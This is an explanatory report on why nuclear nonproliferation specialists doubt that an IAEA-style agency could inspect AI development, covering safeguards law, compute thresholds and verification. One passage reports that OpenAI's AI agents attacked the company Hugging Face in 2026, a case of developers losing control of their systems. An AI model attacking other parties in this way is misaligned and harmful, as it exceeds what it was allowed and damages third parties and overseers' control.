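# Nuclear Nonproliferation Specialists' Objections to an "IAEA for AI"

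## What is an "IAEA for AI", and who in the nuclear field objects to it?

An "IAEA for AI" is any proposed international body that would inspect or verify artificial intelligence (AI) development, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation that checks whether states divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Legal scholars were sketching such a body by 2021. The idea reached a wider public in May 2023, when OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most powerful AI systems would probably need one eventually. The UN Secretary-General, the head of a rival company, academics and a member of the US Congress have since called for something similar. Several people who study nuclear weapons and their control think the model fits AI badly, and the earliest objection discussed here appeared less than three weeks after OpenAI's post.

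### The agency, the treaty and the material

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, and it was founded in 1957. Its statute requires it to promote nuclear energy for peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as it can, that this does not serve a military purpose. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) explains that, to fulfil the second duty, inspectors visit civil sites such as power plants and research reactors in states without nuclear weapons and check that no nuclear material has passed into a weapons programme. This work of inspection, measurement and analysis is called "safeguards".

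Fissile material sustains the explosive chain reaction in a bomb. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda, a nuclear-policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that only two isotopes of two elements, uranium and plutonium, are suitable for the core of a weapon, and that plutonium does not occur naturally. Physics also allows the IAEA to define in advance a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be excluded. Inspectors therefore know which materials to look for and roughly how much matters.

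Most of the states that accept these checks do so because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Panda describes the treaty as a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons renounce them for good and accept verification. In exchange, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed states agree to work toward disarmament. The treaty defines nuclear-armed states as those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, which includes the United States and China. These two countries also lead much of the world's work on frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable current models. An AI agency would therefore have to begin with the countries furthest ahead in the technology, whereas the IAEA made its reputation mainly by checking countries that had given up the dangerous form of one.

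### Chips, compute and weights

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to what a user types. A developer produces the weights in a training run, during which thousands of specialised chips process large amounts of data, often for months, and gradually adjust the numbers. Using the finished model is called inference, which also requires chips. "Compute" means the processing done in training or inference. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

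*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the computation used to train OpenAI's models as about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a ten-thousandfold increase. Belfield thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. A training run of that size would take tens of millions of chips of the class of Nvidia's H100 and some 5 gigawatts of electricity, about the demand of a city of a million people, and the building that housed it would be hard to hide.

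Anyone who has the file containing a model's weights can copy it, and some developers publish theirs. People can download these "open-weight" models, run them on their own machines and modify them, and the developer cannot take them back. Much of the quarrel over an IAEA for AI arises because its supporters tend to have data centres in mind, while its opponents tend to be thinking of the weights.

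### What the proposals ask for

The debate began with OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning future systems far more capable than even a human-level general AI. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, limit how widely they were deployed and set the level of security around them. The three men thought that tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of the scheme, and individual countries could follow. They wanted the agency to leave projects below the threshold alone and not to decide what an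 AI may say.

Of these powers, auditing and inspecting have obvious nuclear counterparts. But holding back a product that fails a safety test is a licensing authority's job, and the IAEA's safeguards inspectors do not license anything.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea on 12 June 2023. Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023) presented this as support for a proposal from AI executives, but his own wording was looser than theirs. According to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023), he said he intended to create a high-level advisory body and "would be favorable to the idea" of an agency inspired by the IAEA. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was looser still. When an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, he called for an international institution and held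 up the IAEA as a guide, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025).

Haydn Belfield, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, has proposed a far more detailed design that starts with national rules for any training run above a compute threshold. Companies would notify their government before such a run, describe their security, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. A regulator could eventually block a run from starting or a model from being sold. Belfield would add an International AI Agency above these national regimes. Its two tasks, copied from the IAEA's, would be to promote research and the sharing of benefits, and to develop safeguards and monitor compliance with them. The agency would grow in stages, starting with joint testing of new models through the existing network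 of government AI safety institutes and moving on to trial inspections of data centres.

A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would play the role of the NPT. It would bar a state from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified its regulation. Enforcement would therefore fall to national regulators and chip-exporting countries, acting on information from the agency's inspectors. The fourth institution in the paper is a US-led partnership that would train frontier models itself.

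Belfield draws on nuclear precedents because he thinks frontier AI training is physical, scarce and visible. He counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinates nuclear exports, but only one to three for many steps in making AI chips. He says the scheme would lose much of its point if progress stopped depending on ever larger training runs, or if developers learned to spread a run over many sites or get the same result from much less computation.

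In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district lies in the Silicon Valley area, called instead for a US–China treaty that would ban "recursive self-improvement", AI that trains and improves itself without people. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* quotes him as wanting it "enforceable and verifiable", with "some monitoring of these frontier labs". According to Financiarul's *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor*, which relays reporting by The Verge, he also wrote to those three Chinese developers and asked whether they would accept inspections by a non-governmental agency if the two countries concluded such a treaty. That agency would differ from the IAEA, which is an organisation of governments. Khanna conceded that full answers and an early agreement were both unlikely.

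The name covers several quite different bodies. OpenAI's authority would judge whether a particular AI system is safe and could hold it back. Belfield's agency would mostly judge whether governments regulate their companies properly. Khanna's inspectors would look for one forbidden activity inside laboratories, which is probably the closest of the three to what safeguards do now. An objection may defeat one of these proposals and barely affect another. If inspectors cannot readily count compute as they do plutonium, a scheme based on compute thresholds is in serious trouble, but one that sends auditors into five or ten companies at known addresses is not. A ban on self-improving AI depends on the chance of catching an undeclared laboratory.

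### Who the critics are

Ian J. Stewart, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, replied to OpenAI in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 9 June 2023, three days before Guterres spoke. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) accepts that safeguards give confidence that inspected material and facilities do not serve weapons programmes. But he argues that nonproliferation measures grew in response to urgent global threats, and concludes that states must agree that a threat is credible, and on what it is, before they act against it together. He thought nobody had yet established a credible path from AI to global catastrophe. According to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, he also argues that private companies dominate AI and that its intangible nature makes it hard to safeguard in the way inspectors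 safeguard nuclear material.

Patricia Lewis and Yasmin Afina published their objection at Chatham House, the London policy institute, later the same month. Lewis, a former research director of the institute, directed its International Security Programme. Afina was a researcher in the security and technology programme at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. They call the IAEA "extraordinarily successful", except that its safeguards failed in Iraq in the late 1980s and it could not help turn North Korea back from nuclear weapons. But they attribute its success to the special materials needed to build a nuclear bomb, which have signatures so distinctive that tiny traces can expose secret work. They describe AI as "essentially software-based", made for mass use, and increasingly available for anyone to download.

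Afina and Lewis also held that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI. The critics' claims about evidence have dated more than anything else they wrote in 2023. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In letters, Khanna treats that attack as the sort of accident governments should prepare for. The attack shows that a leading developer can lose control of its systems, but not how that would end in global catastrophe. Stewart's condition therefore remains unmet in its strict form, although Washington and Beijing have at least agreed to begin a dialogue on AI risks.

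Panda studies nuclear weapons policy and strategy, including how nuclear weapons and AI intersect. He is the Stanton senior fellow in Carnegie's Nuclear Policy Program and the author of *The New Nuclear Age*. One heading in his essay for the Federation of American Scientists reads "fissile material is not compute". He argues that nobody can define a significant quantity of compute as physicists can for plutonium, that data, training methods and model design matter as well as processing power, and that private firms make and distribute the chips, while states have always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes.

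Christopher David LaRoche, who often made this argument with Panda in 2026, is a Stanton fellow in the same Carnegie programme and an assistant professor of international relations at Central European University. In a passage from their September 2026 Foreign Affairs article, reprinted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News September 22, 2026* (2026), the two argue that the leaders of AI companies start with the institutions and then try to make the technology fit, whereas the people who built the bomb started with the weapon and had to imagine institutions for it. They say this approach obscures both what is peculiar to AI and the nuclear institutions' own "failings and fragility". In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) add that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task.

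LaRoche and Panda argue that the nuclear order is shakier than its admirers suppose. Afina and Lewis argue nearly the opposite, that the IAEA works but for reasons AI cannot reproduce. A defender of the analogy has to answer both objections, since answering one does little to answer the other.

Some of the best-known objections come from outside the nonproliferation field. Michael Horowitz, a specialist in defence technology, argued in AI Frontiers that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get elsewhere. Chips come closest, but smugglers have already carried them past export controls, and Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own. He adds that a country either has the bomb or does not, and that even an old and crude one changes its position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance.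 Inspectors from an AI agency would therefore have no single threshold to monitor.

An essay from the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development (CIRSD) lists Stewart, Bill Drexel, Michael Depp, Matt Korda and Divyansh Kaushik among the nuclear experts who have argued against the idea. The label certainly fits Korda, who is associate director of the Nuclear Information Project at the Federation of American Scientists.

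None of the people above is identified as a current or former IAEA inspector. They are analysts of nuclear policy, disarmament and defence who argue from reasoning and the historical record, and they do not claim to have carried out inspections. Tariq Rauf formerly headed verification and security policy at the agency, but the remarks on AI that Deen reports in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* concern its use in the command and control of nuclear weapons. Rauf fears that decisions at machine speed will leave no time for human judgment, and he wants enforceable agreements on how much autonomy such systems may have. These remarks do not establish whether he supports or opposes an agency that inspects AI developers.

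Some evidence suggests that the doubts go beyond a handful of essayists. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held a roundtable in Washington with more than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the event. The participants wanted international engagement on AI but doubted that anyone could create a fully formed counterpart to the nuclear nonproliferation regime. The Federation of American Scientists' summary records their view that models based on the IAEA "may not be applicable". The wording is cautious, and the summary does not give the number of participants who held this view, so it is better evidence that such doubts are respectable in Washington than that most specialists share them.

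Elisabeth Röhrlich is a historian at the University of Vienna and author of *Inspectors for Peace*, a history of the IAEA. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she disputes the argument that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. Most proliferation crises, she writes, were disputes about where the line lay, and states drew it through long political, legal and technical negotiation. She also thinks it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. It took more than a decade after the war to set up the first international nuclear authority, and the resulting safeguards were those that states would accept, not the most foolproof ones. Her history weakens the claim that AI is unique in lacking a clear line, but it also gives no reason to expect that the IAEA could be copied quickly.

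### How common the comparison is

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the most systematic survey of this literature among the works discussed here. Sophia Hatz, of Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She kept the 43 that engage closely with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations. She sorts them by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The IAEA is thus only one of several nuclear-age models that scholars use. Others borrow from deterrence theory, or from the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international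 body.

Hatz searched for nuclear comparisons, so the figure shows that they are popular but not what share of all writing on AI governance makes them. In her judgment, nuclear models appear dominant in proposals about global catastrophe and international security. Other models are also used elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, draws on product safety law.

Hatz knows the critics' case but argues that most of the works she read use the nuclear precedent in ways that do not require AI to resemble nuclear weapons. The precedent provides concepts for describing rivalry between states, examples of policies that failed, and a way to make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but a weaker one of an IAEA for AI, because Hatz accepts that transferring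 a policy directly requires close similarity, and OpenAI and Belfield propose roughly that kind of transfer.

### The objections

- States do not agree on what the danger from AI is, and they built nuclear safeguards against a danger they recognised.
- AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, a material that every developer must have and that an inspector can measure.
- Nobody can say how much compute is dangerous in the way that physicists can say how much plutonium is.
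- Software has no radioactive signature, and nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them.
- Private companies build and own AI, while the nuclear regime grew up around programmes that states controlled.
- AI has uses in every part of the economy, so controls designed for a weapon would fall largely on harmless work.
- The NPT traded restraint for access to technology and a promise of disarmament, and Panda thinks a similar bargain over AI would be "a tall task".
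- The IAEA is a weaker model than it looks, because its legal powers are limited, it promotes the technology it polices, and it cannot force a state that refuses.

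## What is the IAEA allowed to do?

The IAEA has, in some form, two of the powers that OpenAI's post proposed for an AI authority. It can inspect in most countries, and it can audit, but only nuclear material. It has almost none of the other proposed powers and no general authority over nuclear technology. Its inspectors' powers in a given country depend on the agency's founding charter and its agreement with that country, and these agreements differ considerably.

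### The Statute

The IAEA's Statute opened for signature in October 1956 and came into force in 1957. Article II requires the agency to guard against military use only of assistance that it provides itself, or that others provide at its request or under its supervision or control. This duty does not cover a reactor that a country builds with its own money and uranium.

Article III of the IAEA Statute allows the agency to carry out safeguards inspections in two cases. The first is when it has supplied or supervised the materials, equipment or information involved. The second is when states request safeguards. The parties to an arrangement between states can request them for that arrangement, and a single state can request them for any of its own nuclear activities. Nearly all of today's inspections are based on such requests. The article also requires the agency to respect states' sovereign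 rights, subject to the Statute and to the agreements each state has made.

The drafters expected the agency to be a large supplier. Article IX allows members to deposit nuclear material with it, which it would store, guard and pass on to approved projects. A state that took this help would have to accept extensive controls under Article XII. The agency can review a reactor's design and withhold approval if the reactor would serve a military purpose, be unsafe or be hard to inspect. It can insist on safety measures, demand operating records and take custody of surplus fissile material. Its inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" they need to check compliance, and to anyone whose job involves the safeguarded items. If the state breaks its commitments and does not correct the breach, the agency can cut off assistance and take back the equipment.

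On paper, the IAEA has had something close to the powers on OpenAI's list since 1957. But Article XII applies only to the agency's own projects and to arrangements where the parties have asked for safeguards, and only as far as its provisions are relevant to them. A country can therefore avoid these powers by not asking the agency for a project or safeguards.

### Where the duty not to build a bomb comes from

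The IAEA Statute does not forbid countries to make nuclear weapons. That prohibition comes from the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. In Article II, each member state without nuclear weapons promises not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them. Article III requires these states to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, solely to verify that they keep that promise. States that never joined the treaty, such as India, have made no such promise and can build weapons with material they have not placed under safeguards.

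The IAEA could begin checking whole countries only after those countries had agreed to commitments it could check. OpenAI's post describes the inspecting authority in some detail and mentions safety standards, but it doesn't say what governments would first promise one another. An AI agency set up before any such promise would be in the same position as the IAEA in its first decade, when inspectors could go only where someone had asked for them.

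### The three types of agreement

The oldest type of agreement covers only the items it lists, so inspectors who can visit a listed reactor have no right to visit an unlisted one next door. An IAEA account of its own history describes this early approach as "facility oriented", although it also covered the fissile material that a listed facility produced. India still has an agreement of this type. India requested safeguards for its civilian facilities after a joint statement with the United States in July 2005, and the draft agreement applied to the facilities, material and equipment set out in one of its paragraphs (IAEA, 2008).

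States without nuclear weapons that belong to the NPT sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The model is INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972). Each agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, wherever the state controls them, except material still in mining or ore processing and some small exempt quantities.

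The five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) have no obligation to accept any inspection. They have made "voluntary offers", in which the state decides which civilian facilities to open and the agency chooses which of those to inspect. The US agreement dates from 1977 and took effect in December 1980. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy* traces the agreement to 1967, when Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons were objecting that the draft NPT would impose inspections on them alone.

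For AI this last type is the awkward precedent, because under it the United States and China choose what inspectors see.

### How far a comprehensive agreement reaches

Even the broadest agreement limits where inspectors can go and when. They have the most access at the start, when they check a state's first declaration and may go wherever it indicates that there is nuclear material. After that, under the IAEA's model text, routine inspections cover only the accounting records and the "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed on. Inspectors give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and usually a week's notice elsewhere, though they may carry out some routine inspections unannounced.

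The agency may ask for only the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a design especially sensitive, it can require inspectors to read the documents on its premises and not take them away. It can reject any individual inspector, although repeated refusals may go to the Board of Governors, the body of member governments that oversees the agency. It can also send officials to accompany inspectors on every visit. Inspectors may not operate a plant or give orders to its staff.

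The text also rations their time. For a reactor holding more than five "effective kilograms" of nuclear material, the ceiling on routine inspection is a sixth of an inspector-year. An inspector-year means 300 days of up to eight hours, so the reactor gets 50 inspector-days a year at most. An effective kilogram is a unit that weights material by its closeness to weapons use: a kilogram of plutonium counts as one, while a kilogram of uranium enriched to 5 per cent counts as 0.0025, the square of its enrichment. For a plant that processes plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the ceiling is

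30 × √E inspector-days a year,

where E is the plant's inventory or its annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is larger. The ceiling for such a plant never falls below 450 inspector-days, so the formula starts to matter at 225 effective kilograms. At 900 effective kilograms it gives 900 inspector-days. A plant with four times as much material therefore gets only twice as much inspection.

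If the agency considers a state's information inadequate, it may seek a "special inspection" at other places, but it must first consult the state and obtain its agreement. If they disagree, the dispute can go to the Board, which may call on the state to act without delay if it judges the matter essential and urgent.

One exception would be particularly troublesome if an AI treaty copied it. A comprehensive agreement lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as fuelling a submarine's reactor. The state must tell the agency, promise that the material will not go into a weapon, and agree on when safeguards will resume. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified details of it. Armed forces want AI for many purposes that an AI treaty would not forbid, so under the same clause a government could move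 a training run into a classified programme and lawfully keep inspectors out.

### What lies outside the mandate

The IAEA does not limit the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Article VI of the NPT commits every party to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but it sets no numerical warhead limit for inspectors to check.

National regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the agency receives design information about a plant so that it can plan where to take measurements and place seals and cameras. It cannot stop the plant from opening or order an unsafe one to close.

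The agency writes safety standards, and governments take them seriously, but Article III of the IAEA Statute makes them binding only on the agency's own operations and those it assists. The agency applies them to other operations when a state asks. On security, the Statute requires the agency to protect material in its own possession against theft and sabotage, but gives it no authority over guards at plants run by others.

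The fourth gap is weapons design. A comprehensive agreement covers nuclear material, and inspectors' right of entry depends on where that material is. A team that models an implosion on a computer, or tests conventional explosives for a bomb, may be helping its government break the NPT without handling any nuclear material. The agency cannot search laboratories and hard drives at will, but it can ask about such work, and it can seek a special inspection if it thinks it can no longer account for what the state has declared.

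Critics of the analogy could emphasise this last gap more than they do. Much of what an AI inspector would want to examine (research code, training methods, experimental results, the model itself) is information, so it resembles the part of a weapons programme that nuclear inspectors are least entitled to search. Data centres more closely resemble declared nuclear plants.

The table sets the powers that OpenAI asked for in 2023 beside the agency's powers under a comprehensive agreement and under Article XII.

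| Power in OpenAI's post | Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement | In an agency project, or where the parties ask (Article XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect systems | Yes, mainly at agreed points in declared facilities and usually with notice | Yes, at all times, wherever the check requires it |
| Require audits | Yes, of nuclear material and its records | Yes, including operating records and progress reports |
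| Test compliance with safety standards | No | Yes, for health and safety measures that the agency prescribes |
| Restrict deployment | No | Partly: it can withhold approval of a design, stop assistance and withdraw supplied equipment |
| Set levels of security | No | No general power; it must protect material that it holds itself |
| Cover every project above a threshold | Nearly all declared peaceful material, with small exemptions | No, only the project or arrangement concerned |

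These gaps do not refute OpenAI's proposal, which was for "something like" an IAEA, but they weaken the support it can draw from the comparison. The IAEA's record shows that many governments will let foreign inspectors count their nuclear material, but it provides hardly any evidence that governments would let an international body hold back a product their own companies want to sell.

### Checking civilians and checking rivals

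Some of the trouble comes from confusing verification within a state with verification between states, which nuclear specialists treat as separate jobs. Panda and James McKeon, who also has experience in the nuclear weapons field, draw this distinction in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026). The IAEA verifies within states, checking that civilian nuclear programmes are civilian.

In arms control, rival governments agree on a limit, such as a number of missiles or a ban on test explosions, and each judges whether the other's behaviour is consistent with it. Panda and McKeon find no single model for doing this. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, had extremely intrusive inspections. A worldwide network of sensors monitors compliance with the treaty banning nuclear tests entirely from a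 distance.

The two men complain, fairly gently, that people working on AI often treat the IAEA model and the arms control model as the same. The difference would matter if the United States and China agreed to cap the size of their training runs and had a body with the IAEA's rules check compliance. Its inspectors would look at declared civilian data centres, though each government would worry most about the other's military and undeclared ones. The IAEA's model text forbids the agency to share what it learns with other states, except for specific information that the Board needs, so the United States would largely have to rely on the body's conclusions about China. In an arms control treaty, the rivals can agree to exchange data and visits with each other, and each draws its own conclusions.

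A verification system can also be more elaborate than its purpose requires. A government that wants to know whether a company is following national safety rules needs only an auditor with legal access, not the reciprocal system that two hostile powers build to count each other's missiles.

By this test, Khanna's proposed ban on self-improving AI is an arms control agreement, even though its inspectors would enter private laboratories. Belfield's agency, which would certify how well governments regulate their companies, mostly resembles the IAEA. OpenAI's proposed authority has elements of both. It would inspect individual projects, but OpenAI also suggests that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year, and such a limit among rivals raises all the problems of arms control.

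Panda considers verification one of the few areas where the nuclear comparison is useful. He and McKeon think the main obstacles to verification have been political, both domestic and international, and they expect the same for AI however good the technical work becomes. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) warns instead that verification difficulties might make AI agreements infeasible even if states could agree on the rules. Both concerns can hold, since a government that dislikes an agreement can cite weak verification as a reason to refuse it. Baker also compares three types of nuclear agreement before turning to AI, which is a safer way to draw lessons than starting from the IAEA alone.

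### Saudi Arabia's terms

Inspection arrangements can be specific to one country. In November 2026 the IAEA's Board considered a text on inspections under a planned civil nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia had recently accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement but had not signed the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that would let inspectors go to undeclared sites at short notice.

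Saudi Arabia would give inspectors short-notice access to any place on a "covered site", according to the text seen by Reuters and reported in The Straits Times' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*. The agency would have to give at least two hours' notice if its inspectors were already on the site, and at least 24 hours' notice otherwise. Any uranium enrichment or spent fuel reprocessing, the two activities that can yield material for a bomb, would have to take place on a covered site.

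Under the standard comprehensive agreement, routine inspectors usually see agreed strategic points after as much as a week's notice. Under the Saudi-American text, they could ask to see any place on a declared site within a day, but they would get no access to undeclared sites, where a hidden programme would be. The text is in effect a fourth kind of arrangement, stronger than the standard agreement at declared sites but weaker than the Additional Protocol elsewhere.

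Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, called the outcome "very satisfactory" for this particular agreement, but said he would like countries to have Additional Protocols. The Board later approved the text, according to diplomats cited in The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief*. US lawmakers still had to approve the cooperation agreement, which nonproliferation experts criticised for not barring the kingdom from enrichment or reprocessing. Reuters also noted that Grossi was running for UN Secretary-General and needed at least the acquiescence of the United States and the other permanent members of the Security Council. The head of an inspectorate may therefore need the goodwill of governments whose agreements he assesses, though this does not show that Grossi softened his judgment. The head of an AI agency would be in the same position toward Washington and Beijing.

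### The size of the operation

The agency does all this with modest resources. Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, and its total resources are €759 million. Both sums also cover work on nuclear power, medicine, agriculture and safety, so only part of each goes to safeguards. The regular budget follows a rule of "zero nominal growth", which means it does not rise with inflation. The Statute requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum.

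Members do not always pay their contributions to the IAEA's regular budget. The EU complained that €124.2 million was still unpaid, nearly a third of the total assessed for 2025, and warned of a serious risk that the agency would run short of cash.

The IAEA reports that in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of a little more than two per location. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000, according to a video described in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That year it also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Xinhua puts the field verifications in 191 states, but this figure probably counts the states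 covered by safeguards agreements rather than those visited, since the IAEA had agreements in force with exactly 191 states in June 2025.

The IAEA can have safeguards agreements with a country without having concluded that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The EU told the Board that the agency had drawn this "broader conclusion" for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol.

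The scale of inspections looks like one of the smaller obstacles to an AI agency. The IAEA oversees 1,300 nuclear locations on this budget, so regular visits to the few companies that train frontier models would probably be affordable. It is much less certain that those companies' governments would let the inspectors in.

### Did the mandate grow?

Defenders of the analogy can answer that a new AI agency should be compared with the early IAEA rather than today's. In 1957 the IAEA could inspect little besides its own projects, and it now has agreements with almost every country. An AI agency could start just as small, as Belfield's proposed agency would.

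The history supports them on coverage. The IAEA account describes the NPT as bringing a shift from arrangements for particular facilities to a system for the full nuclear fuel cycle. The agency did not have to change its Statute for this, because Article III already let it inspect any nuclear activity at a state's request. Amending the Statute would have been difficult, since an amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. People drafting a charter for an AI agency might well include a provision as broad as Article III.

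The NPT persuaded states to accept safeguards partly by offering them the right to share in peaceful nuclear technology and partly through pressure. Its Article III forbids all parties to supply nuclear material, or specialised equipment for making it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the resulting material comes under safeguards. For states that accepted, safeguards widened to cover the whole country, but inspectors had weaker powers at each plant than the IAEA's Statute had envisaged. Article XII of the Statute allows inspectors access at all times to all places, while the 1972 text gives them only strategic points, minimum information and a limited number of inspector-days.

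Later extensions of IAEA inspections also followed political pressure, bargaining or the failure of earlier inspections. The United States opened civilian facilities to inspectors after its allies complained of unequal treatment, under an agreement that took effect thirteen years after they complained. India accepted safeguards on its civilian reactors as part of an understanding with the United States about nuclear trade. The Additional Protocol followed the discovery that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors, and states can still decline it, as Saudi Arabia has.

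The IAEA needs a state's consent to make even small changes to their safeguards arrangements. Some states with little or no nuclear material have a "small quantities protocol", which suspends many of the usual checks. In 2005 the Board decided to tighten the standard text, but the director general had to exchange letters with each state that had the old version. Two decades later some states still had the old version, and the IAEA announced that it could no longer draw any safeguards conclusion about them.

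Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement copies the part of this history that worked, which was attaching conditions to supplies. It could influence a country that has to import its chips, but it would have far less influence over the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, or over China if it learns to make its own. The growth that defenders point to has all been in checking nuclear material. In almost seventy years, states have not given the IAEA a general power to license reactors or shut them down, which is the nearest nuclear equivalent to OpenAI's limits on deployment.

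## Does promoting a technology weaken the policing of it?

The IAEA helps countries adopt nuclear technology and also inspects how they use it. Critics of the nuclear regime object to this combination, and an AI agency built the same way would have the same problem. Belfield proposes such an agency, with a "dual mandate" copied from the IAEA's. Political scientists have tested statistically whether civilian nuclear assistance leads to nuclear weapons, and they disagree.

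### How one agency came to have both tasks

Eisenhower put promotion first in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. He proposed that governments with nuclear stockpiles give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new agency, whose "more important responsibility" would be to find peaceful uses for it in agriculture, medicine and electricity for countries short of power. In a line that Afina and Lewis quote, he hoped that splitting the atom might help to unify a divided world. Congress then had to pass a new act in 1954 to allow cooperation with other countries, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had kept nuclear knowledge largely secret.

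The plan was also meant to improve security. In *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* (2012), the political scientist Robert Brown describes the agency's purpose as reducing the incentives to pursue nuclear weapons. A government that could get reactors and training from abroad would have less reason to develop nuclear technology alone and would accept inspectors as a condition of the help.

Article II of the IAEA's Statute puts promotion before policing, as Eisenhower did. The agency must "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance serves no military purpose. The NPT made explicit the exchange of peaceful nuclear technology for nonproliferation promises. Its Article IV affirms the "inalienable right" of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy, as long as they keep those promises, and commits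 parties that can help others develop it to do so, especially in states without nuclear weapons.

The IAEA calls its aid "technical cooperation". It provides training, equipment and expert advice. Some of this has little to do with reactors, such as the help with food insecurity and public health that Davenport (2022) mentions in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*. American officials have presented the aid as part of the bargain. Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, gave a speech in Vienna called *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* (2018), whose subtitle describes the aid as benefits that the developing world gets from the nonproliferation regime. Stern and Pepper (2013), in *Building an Effective Nonproliferation Program*, call effective safeguards a condition for making the world safe for nuclear energy, which would mean that inspection supports promotion.

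### The case that civilian help spreads weapons

There are two objections to having one agency both promote and police a technology. The agency may train the staff of future weapons programmes when it spreads know-how, and it may inspect its clients leniently because it needs their goodwill. Researchers have studied the spread of know-how far more closely than lenient inspection.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) sets out several ways a civilian programme could lead to a bomb, then disputes how much they matter. Physicists and engineers trained on reactors could later work on weapons. Power reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, which a country can extract if it is able to reprocess spent fuel. A nuclear bureaucracy may lobby for a weapons programme to increase its budget or prestige. A power programme also provides an innocent explanation for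 buying sensitive equipment. Article IV makes that explanation more plausible, because the technology it guarantees can include enrichment and reprocessing plants.

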